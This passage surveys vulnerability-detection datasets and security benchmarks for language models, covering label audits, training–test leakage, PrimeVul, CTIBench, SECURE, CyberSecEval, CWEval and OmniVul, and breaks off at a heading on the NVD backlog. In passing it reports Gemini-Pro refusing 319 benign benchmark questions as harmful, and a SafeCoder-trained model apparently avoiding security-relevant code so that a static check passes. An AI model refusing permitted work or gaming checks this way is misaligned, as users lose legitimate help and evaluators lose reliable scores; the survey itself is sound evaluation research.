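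By 2023 researchers were reporting lower scores on larger and less balanced data. Chen and colleagues trained 11 models, none with more than 220 million parameters, and tested them on held-out functions from DiverseVul and the five earlier collections. The best, the code model NatGen, had an F1 of 47.2%. Its accuracy was 92.3%, but calling every function safe would have been about 92% accurate because so few were vulnerable. NatGen also wrongly flagged 3.5% of safe functions, or about 700 false alarms in a project with 20,000 safe functions.

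Even the 47.2% came from a random split, like the one Zhou and colleagues used, in which functions from the same project can appear in both the training and test data. When Chen and colleagues instead tested models on projects left out of the training data, scores fell sharply, in one comparison from 49% to 9.4%. They don't know why, but suggest that the models may have learned coding habits specific to the projects they trained on.

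## 2023 to 2026: audits of labelled code and the datasets built in reply

A script that labels every function in a fix as vulnerable will mislabel some of them, and for several years nobody had a good idea how many. Chen and colleagues provided an early estimate when they checked DiverseVul's vulnerable labels by hand and found only 60% correct. Another audit from 2023 found 20 to 71% of labels wrong, a range that later papers often quote.

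### Where the 20 to 71% comes from

Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, picked one dataset for each way of getting labels: Big-Vul, Devign, Juliet and D2A. In D2A, which is drawn from six open-source projects, a function counts as vulnerable if a static analyser's warning about it disappears after a bug fix.

The researchers drew 70 functions labelled vulnerable from each dataset. Two of them separately read the fixing commit, any description of the flaw and the whole function, then judged whether the changed lines were related to the reported flaw. Their agreement was moderate to strong (0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and they settled disagreements by discussion. They didn't test whether anyone could exploit the flaw, and they counted doubtful labels as correct. They didn't check the "safe" labels, because nothing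 can confirm that code has no flaws.

They found no wrong labels in Juliet, 20% in Devign, 45.7% in Big-Vul and 71.4% in D2A. The top of the range therefore has nothing to do with CVE records. It reflects a static analyser, and over 97% of the warnings in D2A belong to that tool's least reliable class. For a dataset mined from CVE records the relevant figure is 45.7%, give or take about ten points because the sample was small. (A sample of 70 could also easily miss errors like the ones NIST fixed in Juliet 1.3.)

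Of the 32 wrong labels in the Big-Vul sample, 15 came from a commit that didn't fix the reported vulnerability. Most of these involved Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser. Chromium supplies 36% of Big-Vul's vulnerable functions, but its developers don't work on GitHub, and the dataset's links to its fixes were mostly wrong. Another nine labels came from changes that accompanied a real fix. For example, a developer who fixes a buffer overflow may add a size parameter to the faulty function and then have to edit every function that calls it. The script labels all the callers vulnerable too. The other eight came from tangled commits, in which a developer fixes a flaw and also restyles, reorganises or moves other code.

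Croft and colleagues also ran detectors on the relabelled samples, and precision fell by 29% for Devign, 50% for Big-Vul and 80% for D2A. The wrong labels alone would produce roughly these drops, because every function in the samples was originally labelled "vulnerable" and so every alarm had counted as correct.

### Why audits of the same dataset disagree

Later audits got very different results from the same data. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, had three people vote on 50 functions from Devign's public release. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, had two security researchers spend more than 150 hours on 100 functions from each of three datasets. The table gives the share of "vulnerable" labels that each team judged correct.

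| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80% | – | 24% | 47% |
| Big-Vul | 54% | 25% | – | 39% |
| CVEfixes | – | 52% | – | – |
| DiverseVul | – | 60% | – | 65% |

Sampling error can't explain the gap between 80% and 24%. Risse and colleagues offer two explanations, and the more convincing is that the teams had different ideas of a correct label. Croft's team could accept a function that merely calls a vulnerable one, while Risse's team accepted only the function at fault. Ding's team was stricter still, and rejected a function if the vulnerability was spread across several. Risse and colleagues also suggest that Croft's team got a higher figure partly because it counted safe functions, whose labels are more often right, but Croft and colleagues state that they checked only functions labelled vulnerable.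 Ding's team also found that many of Devign's commits didn't fix a security flaw at all, though Zhou and colleagues' experts had spent 600 hours sorting them.

An error rate for one of these datasets therefore means little without the rule used to judge whether a label was correct. Even so, no team judged more than 65% of the labels correct in any dataset built from CVE records or security issues.

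### Copies in the training data

Duplicates can raise a score even when every label is right, because a model may have memorised a test function that also appears in the training set. Croft and colleagues found that near copies with the same label made up 10% of Devign, 17% of Big-Vul, 84% of Juliet and 98% of D2A. When they removed the copies shared between training and test data, the share of vulnerable functions caught by the detector LineVul fell from 63% to 5% on D2A, but its overall score hardly changed on Big-Vul.

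Duplicate fixes mattered a great deal for VulRepair, a 2022 model that writes fixes for vulnerable functions. It receives a function with the faulty lines marked, and its answer counts as correct only if it is identical to the developers' fix. Its creators reported 44% accuracy on a dataset they built by merging Big-Vul and CVEfixes, which contain many of the same fixes. The Association for Computing Machinery had given the dataset a badge that requires an independent audit.

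Yadav and Wilson (*R+R*, 2025) became suspicious when the model made repairs that required information found only in the repaired code. They found that 796 of the 1,615 distinct test items were also in the training data. Accuracy averaged 40% over six training runs on the data as published. It fell to 9% when they removed the shared items from the training set, and to 13% when they removed them from the test set instead. A lack of training data can't explain the 13%, because the model in that run still trained on every distinct example in the original training set. *Multi-LLM Collaboration + Data-Centric Innovation = 2x Better Vulnerability Repair* (2024) reports a similar fall, from 44.2% to 10.2%.

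Some copies were harder to spot because they had different CWE numbers. Big-Vul and CVEfixes date from different years, and the NVD changed some labels in between. When Yadav and Wilson ignored the CWE number while searching for copies, the two results fell further, to 7% and 10%.

They also read 68 of the remaining test items by hand. Only 21 had both a correct label and enough code to show the flaw and its repair. The sample is small and comes from a top-ten list of dangerous weaknesses, but it doesn't cover CWE-20 and CWE-125, the two on that list with the most test items. The models can score higher, however. VulRepair reached 19% and a similar model, UniXcoder, reached 26% after first training on a large set of ordinary bug fixes, also cleared of duplicates.

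### How PrimeVul chooses its labels

Ding and colleagues responded to these problems with PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions. They pooled the commits from Big-Vul, CVEfixes, DiverseVul and a similar collection called CrossVul, and left out Devign. Instead of labelling every changed function vulnerable, they kept only those that met one of two rules:

- **OneFunc.** The function is the only one that the security fix changed.
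- **NVDCheck.** The NVD's description names the function, or it names the file and the fix changed no other function in that file.

Heartbleed shows how the rules differ. Its fix changed two functions, so neither passes OneFunc. Both pass NVDCheck, however, because they are in separate files, `d1_both.c` and `t1_lib.c`, and the NVD's description names both files. If the developer had also tidied up another function in `t1_lib.c`, neither function in that file would have passed, because the description doesn't name any functions.

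In a manual check like the earlier one of Devign, 86% of PrimeVul's OneFunc labels and 92% of its NVDCheck labels were correct. For SVEN, a hand-labelled dataset, the figure was 94%. With samples of 50 functions, the difference between 92% and 94% is one function. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions covering 140 CWEs, while SVEN has about 800 covering nine.

The rules favour flaws that developers could fix in one place, so vulnerabilities that involve several functions are probably underrepresented. The manual check covered only functions labelled vulnerable. Ding and colleagues still treat the other 228,800 functions as safe because the fix left them unchanged or had already repaired them. That assumption failed for OpenSSL's `dtls1_reassemble_fragment`.

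To remove duplicates, the PrimeVul paper strips out spaces, tabs and line breaks before comparing functions. This catches copies that DiverseVul's method missed. In DiverseVul, 3.3% of the vulnerable functions in the test data also appeared in the training data, compared with 12.7% in Big-Vul and 18.9% in CVEfixes.

They also split the data by date. They use the oldest 80% of the functions for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing, and keep functions from the same commit together. A random split can put a fix in the training set and the older, vulnerable version in the test set.

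### From 68% to 3%, or to 18%

In PrimeVul's best-known result, the 7-billion-parameter code model StarCoder2 had an F1 of 68.26% when Ding and colleagues trained and tested it on Big-Vul, but only 3.09% when they tested the same model on PrimeVul. Flagging every function would have given a higher F1, roughly 5%.

This comparison mixes two effects, because the model was trained on Big-Vul's labels and tested on different ones. When Ding and colleagues both trained and tested StarCoder2 on PrimeVul, it scored 18.05%. The fall from 68% to 18% is a fairer measure of how much Big-Vul overstated the model's performance, though part of it may reflect PrimeVul's lower share of vulnerable functions. The model was still close to useless in practice, because it missed 90% of vulnerable functions when false alarms were limited to 0.5% of safe ones.

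Ding and colleagues also devised a test that pairs a vulnerable function with its repaired version, where the two must share at least 80% of their text. A model sees the functions separately and passes only if it labels the first vulnerable and the second safe. StarCoder2 passed on 2.3% of pairs and labelled both versions safe on 88%. GPT-4, reasoning step by step without special training for the task, passed on 12.94%. Flipping a fair coin for each function would pass on 25%.

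Newer models have not done much better on these pairs. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) ran seven models on 200 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 got 9% right, GPT-5.2 got 8% and Grok 4.3 got 18%. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 17%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite one far better result, 64% on 435 PrimeVul pairs, from a multi-agent system that first works out how the code is supposed to behave.

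These models are no worse than a coin, which gets as many pairs backwards as it gets right, because they rarely get a pair backwards. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, over 40% of them from PrimeVul, Opus 4.8 got 17.7% right and 1.9% backwards, so it was right about nine times in ten when it gave the two versions different verdicts. But it gave both versions the same verdict in 80% of pairs. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82%.

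Wrong labels can't explain failures on this scale if PrimeVul's labels are about 90% correct. But Cichoń and Dmitruk had no figure for how well people do on the same pairs, and there is good reason to think people would struggle too.

### Functions that nobody can judge alone

Risse and colleagues argue that the task itself is badly defined. They surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection from leading venues between 2020 and 2024. In 88% of them, the task was to decide whether a single function is vulnerable, given only its code. But whether a function is dangerous often depends on code elsewhere in the program.

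Their example is CVE-2021-29599, in which a function divides by `num_splits` and crashes if it is zero. The same code is vulnerable if any caller passes on a zero from an attacker, but not if every caller checks the number first.

To find out how common this is, they examined the 151 functions that really were vulnerable among the 300 they had relabelled. The two researchers judged whether they could have identified each flaw from the function alone. They agreed on 98% of the functions, and after discussion concluded that they could not have done so for any of the 151. The missing information was usually the behaviour of another function that the vulnerable one calls (43 to 52% of cases, depending on the dataset) or the values that callers pass to it (40 to 47%). The rest depended on type definitions, global variables or the system on which the program runs.

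The researchers also tried to invent a plausible program in which each of 90 functions labelled safe would be vulnerable, and they succeeded for 82.

Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only counts of the words in each function. Its F1 was 86% on Big-Vul, against 96% for the best published detector, and 62% on Devign, against 68%. A high score on either dataset is therefore not evidence that a detector understands code, though this result doesn't prove that the published detectors relied on word counts. The classifier did much worse on DiverseVul, where its F1 was 11%, against 48% for the best detector.

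Certainty from the function alone is a demanding standard. An experienced reviewer would immediately flag the unchecked length in the old Heartbleed code, but to be certain it was a flaw, they would need to know that no earlier code had compared that length with the size of the message. A function-level label can therefore be true of the program even when someone reading only the function has to estimate it. A test built on such labels measures how well a model guesses at the missing code. That may be worth knowing, but a perfect score is unattainable and nobody knows what the best possible score is.

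The text of a function seems to hold some usable information about whether it is vulnerable. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of 67 open models. On pairs of nearly equal length, the classifiers picked out the vulnerable version in a median of 78% of cases, far more often than the models' own answers did. However, the classifiers seem to have learned what a typical patch looks like, because the median was only 55%, close to chance, when the patch had removed code instead of adding it.

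### Supplying the missing code

One response is to give the model more of the program. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, built CORRECT, a test with 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code from 364 projects. Each function comes with the relevant functions it calls, the functions those call in turn, and any type definitions and global variables involved. This context averages about 13,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with about 1,600 for the function-level code. A manual audit of 50 pairs found 98% of the labels correct.

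CVE-2017-7875 shows why this helps. The vulnerable function stores a message's length in a variable that is too small, so a message over 64 kilobytes makes the program reserve too little memory and write past the end. The patch uses a larger variable. GPT-4o, shown only the patched function, flagged it because it requests memory through `erealloc` without checking whether the request failed, which would normally be a bug. The missing check is harmless because `erealloc` shuts the program down if it can't get the memory, but the patched function alone doesn't show this.

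The same function also reads 12 bytes of input without checking that 12 bytes are available. Whether this is safe depends on the callers, which CORRECT doesn't include. Li, Xu and colleagues instead tell the model which parameters are irrelevant to the known flaw, and mark the relevant statements with a comment. These marks prevent speculation about unrelated inputs, but they also reveal roughly where to look, which someone looking for unknown flaws wouldn't know.

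The scoring is also more forgiving than PrimeVul's. GPT-4o judges whether the model's explanation matches the recorded flaw. If a model flags the repaired version for an unrelated reason, the lenient mode counts this as correct, while in strict mode the model is told to disregard that reason and look again, up to four times. But a model that flags the vulnerable version for the wrong reason gets no credit, which is stricter than PrimeVul. The best of 13 models, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50% on plain yes-or-no answers. That is encouraging, but the hints and different scoring prevent a direct comparison with the PrimeVul results.

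Ahmed, Harzevili and colleagues (2025), in *SECVULEVAL*, also require the model to name the vulnerable statements and explain why they are vulnerable. Their dataset has 25,440 C and C++ functions, linked to 5,867 CVE records. They keep a changed function only if it is the only one changed in its file or if the CVE description or commit message mentions it, which is a looser version of PrimeVul's rules. GPT-4.1 chose the code outside each function that a reader would need, using the five kinds of dependence that Risse and colleagues had listed. The researchers manually checked 100 functions, excluded four, and found its choice right about 83% of the time. Since GPT-4.1 had seen the patch and the CVE description, the code it chose may again hint at the answer. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, still had an F1 of only 23.83%.

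The VulnSage benchmark lets a model answer "not sure". Li, Xu and colleagues object that this doesn't supply the missing context. Risse and colleagues had considered the same idea, but a model that abstained whenever it needed more context could detect only self-contained flaws, and they had found no such flaws.

### Keeping only self-contained functions

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) introduced BenchVul, a dataset limited to functions that a reader can judge without seeing other code. It has 50 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions for each weakness in MITRE's 2024 Top 25. A language model first filtered out changes unrelated to security, and one researcher reviewed every remaining candidate. Seven researchers later checked a sample of 275 pairs and judged 253 (92%) to be genuine, self-contained and correctly labelled.

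The kind of flaw probably explains part of why they found so many when Risse and colleagues had found none in 151. Risse's sample was mostly C code with memory errors, while BenchVul includes weaknesses such as hard-coded passwords, which a reader can often see in the function itself. BenchVul's reviewers may also have applied a looser standard. BenchVul also includes synthetic functions. Where real examples ran short, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote vulnerable functions and their repairs, and GPT-4o checked them. The seven public datasets that Li, Bui and colleagues had merged held only 21 examples of hard-coded credentials, so a model must have written at least 29 of the 50 in BenchVul.

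### Language models as label checkers

Language models can also clean datasets too big for people to read. CleanVul, which some of the same researchers released in 2024, uses a language model to filter out commits that don't fix vulnerabilities. Li, Bui and colleagues put CleanVul's label accuracy at 90.6%, a little above the 86% they give for PrimeVul.

Li, Bui and colleagues used three agents to build TitanVul, their training set. An "auditor" reads the code change, the commit message and the CWE label and decides whether the change fixes a real vulnerability. A "critic" looks for mistakes in that assessment, and a third agent weighs the two and scores the fix from 0 to 3. This review and the removal of duplicates cut 304,726 candidate pairs to 38,863. They report a human check for BenchVul but none for TitanVul, so the accuracy of TitanVul's labels is unknown.

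The evidence for TitanVul is indirect. It comes from training UniXcoder on several datasets and testing each version on BenchVul, where guessing gets 50%. The version trained on Big-Vul got 77.6% on held-out Big-Vul functions but only 51.9% on BenchVul. The version trained on TitanVul got 58.4% on held-out TitanVul functions and 76.7% on BenchVul. This is good evidence that TitanVul is better training data than Big-Vul for this test. But models usually do worse on an outside test, so the TitanVul version's higher score on BenchVul suggests that BenchVul is easier than TitanVul's own test functions, or that many of TitanVul's labels are still wrong.

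Adding 100 synthetic vulnerable functions per weakness to the training data raised the BenchVul result to 87.4%. None of the functions were copies of BenchVul items, but the system of agents that wrote them had also written part of BenchVul. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model learning how that system writes vulnerable code.

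## 2023 to 2026: benchmark questions written from CVE, CWE and CISA records

From 2023 on, researchers built benchmarks for language models from CVE records, CWE pages and CISA advisories. These sources are mostly prose, and turning prose into test questions takes less work than turning a code history into labelled functions. In some benchmarks, the correct answer is a field copied from the record. In others, a language model wrote the answer, a formula produced it, or a program checks the tested model's code by inspecting or running it. A mistake in a record does the most harm where researchers copied the answer from that record.

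### SECURE: six tests on industrial control systems

Bhusal, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *SECURE*, tested how well language models could advise people who protect industrial control systems. They built six datasets:

| Dataset | Source | Task | Who or what set the answer | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAET | Pages on industrial systems in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques | Multiple choice | GPT-4o, with human checks | Accuracy |
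| CWET | CWE pages on weaknesses in industrial systems | Multiple choice | GPT-4o, with human checks | Accuracy |
| KCV | CVE records from 2024 | Judge a statement true or false, with the record supplied | GPT-4o, with human checks | Accuracy |
| VOOD | The KCV statements | The same, without the record | The design: "don't know" is always right | Accuracy |
| RERT | CISA advisories | Write the risk summary from the technical details | CISA | ROUGE-L |
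| CPST | CVSS ratings published by CISA | Calculate the severity score | The CVSS formula | Mean absolute deviation |

MAET and CWET have 2,036 questions between them. KCV and VOOD have 466 each, RERT has 1,000 and CPST has 100.

Master's and doctoral students in computer security checked the questions that GPT-4o had written, and a more experienced annotator settled any disagreement with GPT-4o's answer. They removed 97 questions that had several right answers or couldn't be answered from the source page, and corrected another 35. These checks show only that an answer agrees with the page, which could itself be wrong. That is enough for KCV, because it is a reading test. For example, one KCV statement attributes a flaw in PyMySQL, a Python database library, to the way it handles JSON values, while the record attributes it to JSON keys. All seven models answered "true", which is a misreading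 of the record even if the record is wrong about the cause.

RERT uses CISA's own wording as the answer. One item comes from an advisory on LAquis SCADA, a program for controlling industrial equipment. The prompt describes a path traversal flaw (CWE-22, CVE-2024-5040), with a severity score of 7.8, that gives an attacker several ways to reach locations outside their own directory. The model must then write the advisory's risk evaluation. CISA's version begins "Successful exploitation of this vulnerability could allow an attacker to read and write files ...".

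ROUGE-L, the measure for this task, scores two texts from 0 to 1 by the length of the longest series of words they share in the same order. It is a poor measure here because the item includes a sample sentence that starts with the same ten words as CISA's answer. A model that copied those ten words and added "crash the device" would give the wrong risk but score about 0.63 in the usual F1 form of the measure. That is higher than any model's average over the dataset, none of which exceeded 0.54.

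The full results were:

| Dataset | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini-Pro | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAET | 88.6% | 82.8% | 86.2% | 86.3% | 82.1% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| CWET | 89.6% | 84.2% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 83.9% | 80.1% | 83.4% |
| KCV | 87.6% | 78.3% | 83.5% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 64.2% | 79.6% |
| VOOD | 87.9% | 8.4% | 86.7% | 27.1% | 56.4% | 57.1% | 69.3% |
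| RERT | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| CPST (lower is better) | 0.81 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.54 | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.63 |

The models' scores differed most on VOOD. GPT-3.5 gave a don't-know answer to only 8.4% of the statements, although the CVE records were all newer than its training data. When models guessed, they mostly answered "true". Gemini-Pro had the best RERT score but refused 319 of the 1,000 RERT questions as potentially harmful.

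The CPST answers are the most reliable in the benchmark because a formula determines them. For example, one item has the same eight ratings as CVE-2024-0043, so it has the same score of 7.8. But the task mostly tests whether a model can recall and apply the formula. Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program can do this perfectly.

Fourteen people also answered 75 of the questions. They averaged 77% on MAET, 78% on CWET and 68% on KCV, below nearly all the models. The seven working professionals scored slightly lower than the seven doctoral students (72% against 77%). The groups are tiny, but questions like these may reward study more than experience, since a professional who needed a detail from a CWE page would look it up.

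### CTIBench: reproducing the NVD's labels

Four of the same researchers built CTIBench, which model developers were still using in 2026. Three of its five tasks draw on vulnerability data. (The other two concern attackers' techniques and identities.)

For the CWE-mapping task, Alam and colleagues randomly selected 1,000 vulnerabilities from 2024 that had a CWE label in the NVD. They tell the model that it is a cybersecurity expert, give it the CVE description, and ask for the appropriate CWE with a brief justification, ending with a line that contains only the CWE number. The prompt doesn't list any candidates, and the test is closed-book, as Cheng (2026) notes, so the model has to choose among more than 900 entries from memory. Accuracy is the percentage of answers identical to the NVD's.

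The severity task uses another 1,000 descriptions from 2024. The prompt lists the permitted values for the eight CVSS base metrics, and the model chooses one for each. A program then calculates the score from those values, so the model's arithmetic errors can't affect the result as they can in SECURE. Performance is again measured by mean absolute deviation, the average distance between the model's score and the NVD's.

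The benchmark also has 2,500 multiple-choice questions, 750 of them from CWE pages. GPT-4o wrote the great majority. People checked a sample of about 3,000 questions against the source pages, dropped those with several right answers and corrected GPT-4o's mistakes. The paper's listed sources add up to only 2,400 questions, but the list is probably incomplete and the total right, because Alam and colleagues count 4,610 examples in the released benchmark, which is consistent with 2,500 multiple-choice questions.

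These human checks cover only the multiple-choice questions. Alam and colleagues describe no check of the CWE labels or severity ratings, which they took unchanged from the NVD. They also don't state whether NIST, a CNA or CISA supplied each label, or how they handled records with more than one label.

The first results, from 2024, were:

| Model | Multiple choice | CWE mapping | Severity (mean absolute deviation) |
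|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 1.31 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.1% | 67.2% | 1.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 65.4% | 66.6% | 1.09 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.7% | 65.9% | 1.83 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.3% | 44.7% | 1.91 |

For most models, mapping accuracy rose with description length, peaked at 54 to 69 words and fell for the longest descriptions, perhaps because a long description can mention several weaknesses. Alam and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 records from 2021, which they could have seen in training, but four of the five models did slightly worse on them. They conclude that the task is inherently hard. The older labels may partly explain the lower scores, since broad CWE entries used to be more common in the NVD.

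When rating severity, the models were fairly good at judging where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is and whether a user has to act. They were worse at judging the privileges an attacker needs, scope, and the loss of confidentiality and integrity, which CVE descriptions often leave out. All five models overestimated severity more often than they underestimated it.

The severity measure can also hide serious mistakes, because the CVSS formula weights confidentiality, integrity and availability equally. A flaw that anyone can exploit over a network, with low complexity, no user action and unchanged scope, scores 7.5 if its only effect is to expose all the data. It also scores 7.5 if its only effect is to crash the system, so a model that mistook one effect for the other would have a deviation of zero.

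*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) avoids this by counting an answer as correct only if all eight ratings match. It also uses far more records for both tasks (132,103 for CWE mapping and 116,711 for severity) and sorts them by publication date. For CWE mapping, it keeps only records with exactly one valid CWE label and a description of at least 25 words, following AthenaBench, a successor to CTIBench. Where a record has severity ratings from both the NVD and a CNA, it uses the NVD's. These rules make the answer key more consistent but don't test whether the labels are correct.

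### CTIBench scores since 2024

The highest published score for CWE mapping seems to be about 86%, for Sec-Gemini v1, a security model from Google. Mosievskiy estimated that figure from a chart because the exact value isn't public. Other models score much lower. The top score on the leaderboard in Wizwand's *Root Cause Mapping on CTIBench RCM* in January 2026 was 75.3%, for Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, a small security model from Cisco. GPT-4.1 had 73.0% and GPT-5 had 72.8%. These figures appear to come from Cisco's *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), whose prompt differs a little from the original in that it specifies the "most appropriate" CWE and fixes the format of the last line.

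With 1,000 questions, each of these scores has a margin of error of nearly three points, so GPT-5's score can't be distinguished from GPT-4's 72.0% in 2024. Multiple-choice scores rose much more over the same period. GPT-4 scored 71.0%, and GPT-5 scores 81.9% on Wizwand's leaderboard *Multiple Choice Question Answering on CTIBench MCQA*. Another Wizwand leaderboard, *Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence Analysis on CTI-Bench*, lists GPT-5 at only 76.5%, so the set-up also affects the score. All of these scores date from January 2026 or earlier, and stronger models have come out since.

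GPT-5 is far better than GPT-4 at most things, so it would be strange if it were no better at recognising weaknesses. More likely, many of the remaining misses are cases where the description doesn't settle the answer or the NVD's label isn't the best one. Rescoring the answers under the CWE hierarchy is one way to find out how many. If the estimate of 86% for Sec-Gemini is about right, the highest achievable score is probably above 75%.

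Learning how the NVD labels records also seems to help a great deal. Mosievskiy's classifier was trained on labelled CVE records from 1999 to 2026, excluding those in CTIBench. Its accuracy on CWE mapping is comparable to that of Cisco's models, although it has only 125 million parameters, a 64th as many. It can't hold a conversation or explain its answers.

Some general-purpose models do surprisingly badly on CWE mapping. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested 11 small and mid-sized models ten times each. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 averaged 36.1% on CWE mapping, slightly below the 4-billion-parameter version (38.2%), yet it had the best severity score of the 11. It seems unlikely that the larger Gemma understands severity so well and weaknesses so poorly. The model may be choosing CWEs at a different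 level of detail from the NVD, or getting the answer format wrong.

A sample item in *CTIArena* (2025), a later benchmark, asks which CWE is the root cause of CVE-2025-52988. The expected answer is CWE-78. The item gives only the CVE number, without the description, so a model has to remember the record or look it up.

### CyberSecEval: rules that write the test and mark it

Other benchmarks use CWE to judge code that models write. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, wanted to measure how often coding assistants produce insecure code. Their team, led from Meta, wrote a static analyser called the Insecure Code Detector, whose 189 rules look for patterns that belong to 50 CWEs in eight programming languages. No CVE record lies behind an individual test. The rules produce both the questions and the verdicts:

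1. The detector searches open-source code for a match, such as a call to `strcpy()`, a C function that copies text without checking that it fits.
2. For an "autocomplete" test, the model gets the ten lines before the match and continues the code. For an "instruct" test, a language model turns the surrounding code into a request, such as to write code that parses a CSV file in C.
3. The detector inspects what the model wrote. The model passes if no rule matches.

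Bhatt and colleagues checked the detector by labelling 50 of the models' answers in each language by hand. The detector had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%, so few of the answers it flagged were secure, but it missed about a fifth of the insecure ones. On average it flagged 30% of the answers from seven models. If its precision and recall hold for the whole test, the true share of insecure answers was about 36%.

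They also found that models better at coding wrote insecure code more often, and suggest that such models are also better at learning insecure practices from their training data. Some of this correlation comes from their measure of coding quality, which is how closely an answer resembles the original code. Every original contains the insecure pattern that the detector found, so a model that reproduced the original perfectly would get full marks for quality and fail the security test.

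### CWEval: running the code instead

Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *CWEVAL* that rules like these are too unreliable to judge code. CyberSecEval includes 1,916 samples that its detector had flagged as vulnerable in their original projects, but Peng and colleagues found that it flagged only 562 of them in the form supplied. The samples are fragments, often with syntax errors and missing dependencies, which the detector handles badly. This doesn't refute the 79% recall that Bhatt and colleagues measured on models' answers, but it makes their sample of 50 answers per language look like weak support for that figure.

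Better analysers also miss insecure code. Peng and colleagues examined a rule in CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, that another benchmark, SecurityEval, uses for CWE-20. The task is to redirect visitors only to addresses that belong to `example.com`. A program that checks only whether the host name contains "example.com" would also let through `a.example.com.attack.com`. The rule catches this flaw when the program compares the host name directly with the text, but misses it when the program first stores the text in a variable called `DOMAIN`.

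Peng and colleagues also give an example of a CodeQL false alarm, but the warning is correct. The program they consider secure takes the last two parts of the host name and checks that they end in "example.com". `attack-example.com` passes that check, so the program would send visitors to the attacker's site. Peng and colleagues' own security tests include the same address and would have caught the mistake, so the example still supports their method.

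CWEval evaluates model-written code by running it. Its 119 tasks cover 31 CWEs in five programming languages, and each task has tests of whether the program does its job and whether it is secure. The security tests may check the program's output, stop it if it runs too long, or use a tool that reports out-of-bounds memory access. For every task, the researchers also wrote a secure solution that passes all the tests and an insecure one that works but fails at least one security test. The CWE number only identifies the subject of a task, so a dispute over the right entry can't change a score. The tests can still miss attacks that nobody thought to include.

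On its first attempt, GPT-4o wrote a working program 81% of the time and one that was also secure 50% of the time. The instructions don't mention security because Peng and colleagues wanted to imitate a user who doesn't think about it. Adding a sentence that asked for secure code helped some models. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's chance of producing at least one working and secure program in ten attempts rose from 56% to 66%.

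Testing function and security on the same task also exposed a flaw in earlier results. SafeCoder, a method of training models to write safer code, had seemed in separate tests to make CodeLlama 7B much more secure without making it less functional. On CWEval, the SafeCoder version had an 18% chance of producing a working and secure program in ten attempts, compared with 41% for the original model. A static analyser will pass a program that does nothing, and Peng and colleagues suspect that the SafeCoder version had learned to avoid security-sensitive code altogether.

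### OmniVul: 23 questions about each vulnerability

In the benchmarks above, each question stands alone, but an analyst usually has a series of questions about the same flaw. *OmniVul* (Kandalam, Duong and colleagues, 2026) arranges 2,000 Linux-related CVEs as conversations. The model first classifies code as vulnerable or not, then identifies the CVE, and then answers questions on 23 attributes, including the weakness type, root cause, attack steps and patch date.

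The reference answers come from 13 sources, including the NVD, the Linux code history, exploit archives and developers' mailing lists. GPT-4o wrote the 46,000 answers from passages that a search program selected for each CVE. Two experts checked the answers for 100 CVEs, spending about 50 hours each, and one of the authors settled their disagreements. A language model then graded the answers for another 200 CVEs, and the experts' grades were used to estimate its grading error. Nearly all the attributes scored close to 5 out of 5 in both checks. The weakest was the patch code, which the experts gave 3.98 for correctness. The grading model compared each answer with the passages it was written from, so it would miss an error in the NVD or on a mailing list.

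Kandalam and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o itself. They rank Gemini 2.5 first at detecting vulnerabilities, with a weighted F1 of 76.9%, but they also report that it flagged 363 of 400 vulnerable samples and 121 of 122 safe ones. Those counts give a weighted F1 of about 63%, lower than the score of about 66% that a model would get by flagging every sample.

The five models identified the right CVE from the code 43 to 51% of the time when the prompt included web search results. Without search results, the best model, Claude 4, was right 14% of the time, and Qwen 3 was never right.

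For the 23 attributes, another language model compared each answer with the reference and graded it from 1 to 5. Claude 4 scored highest on 10 attributes, so GPT-4o doesn't seem to have gained much from having written the references. All the models scored poorly on the patch date, with averages between 1.2 and 1.6. This may be partly because the question is ambiguous, since a Linux fix can have one date in the code history and another for each distribution that ships it.

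The models averaged between 4.0 and 4.7 for explaining the root cause of a vulnerability, but only 2.7 to 3.3 for naming its type. They probably often described the flaw correctly but gave it a different name from the one in the reference, since a model that understands what went wrong in the code would usually know what kind of mistake it was.

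## 2024 to 2026: NVD stops labelling every vulnerability

CTIBench and similar benchmarks copy their answers from labels in the NVD. For years, NIST's analysts tried to label every new record, and they generally kept up. This work nearly stopped in February 2024, and since 15 April 2026 NIST has no longer aimed to label every new record.

### How the backlog began

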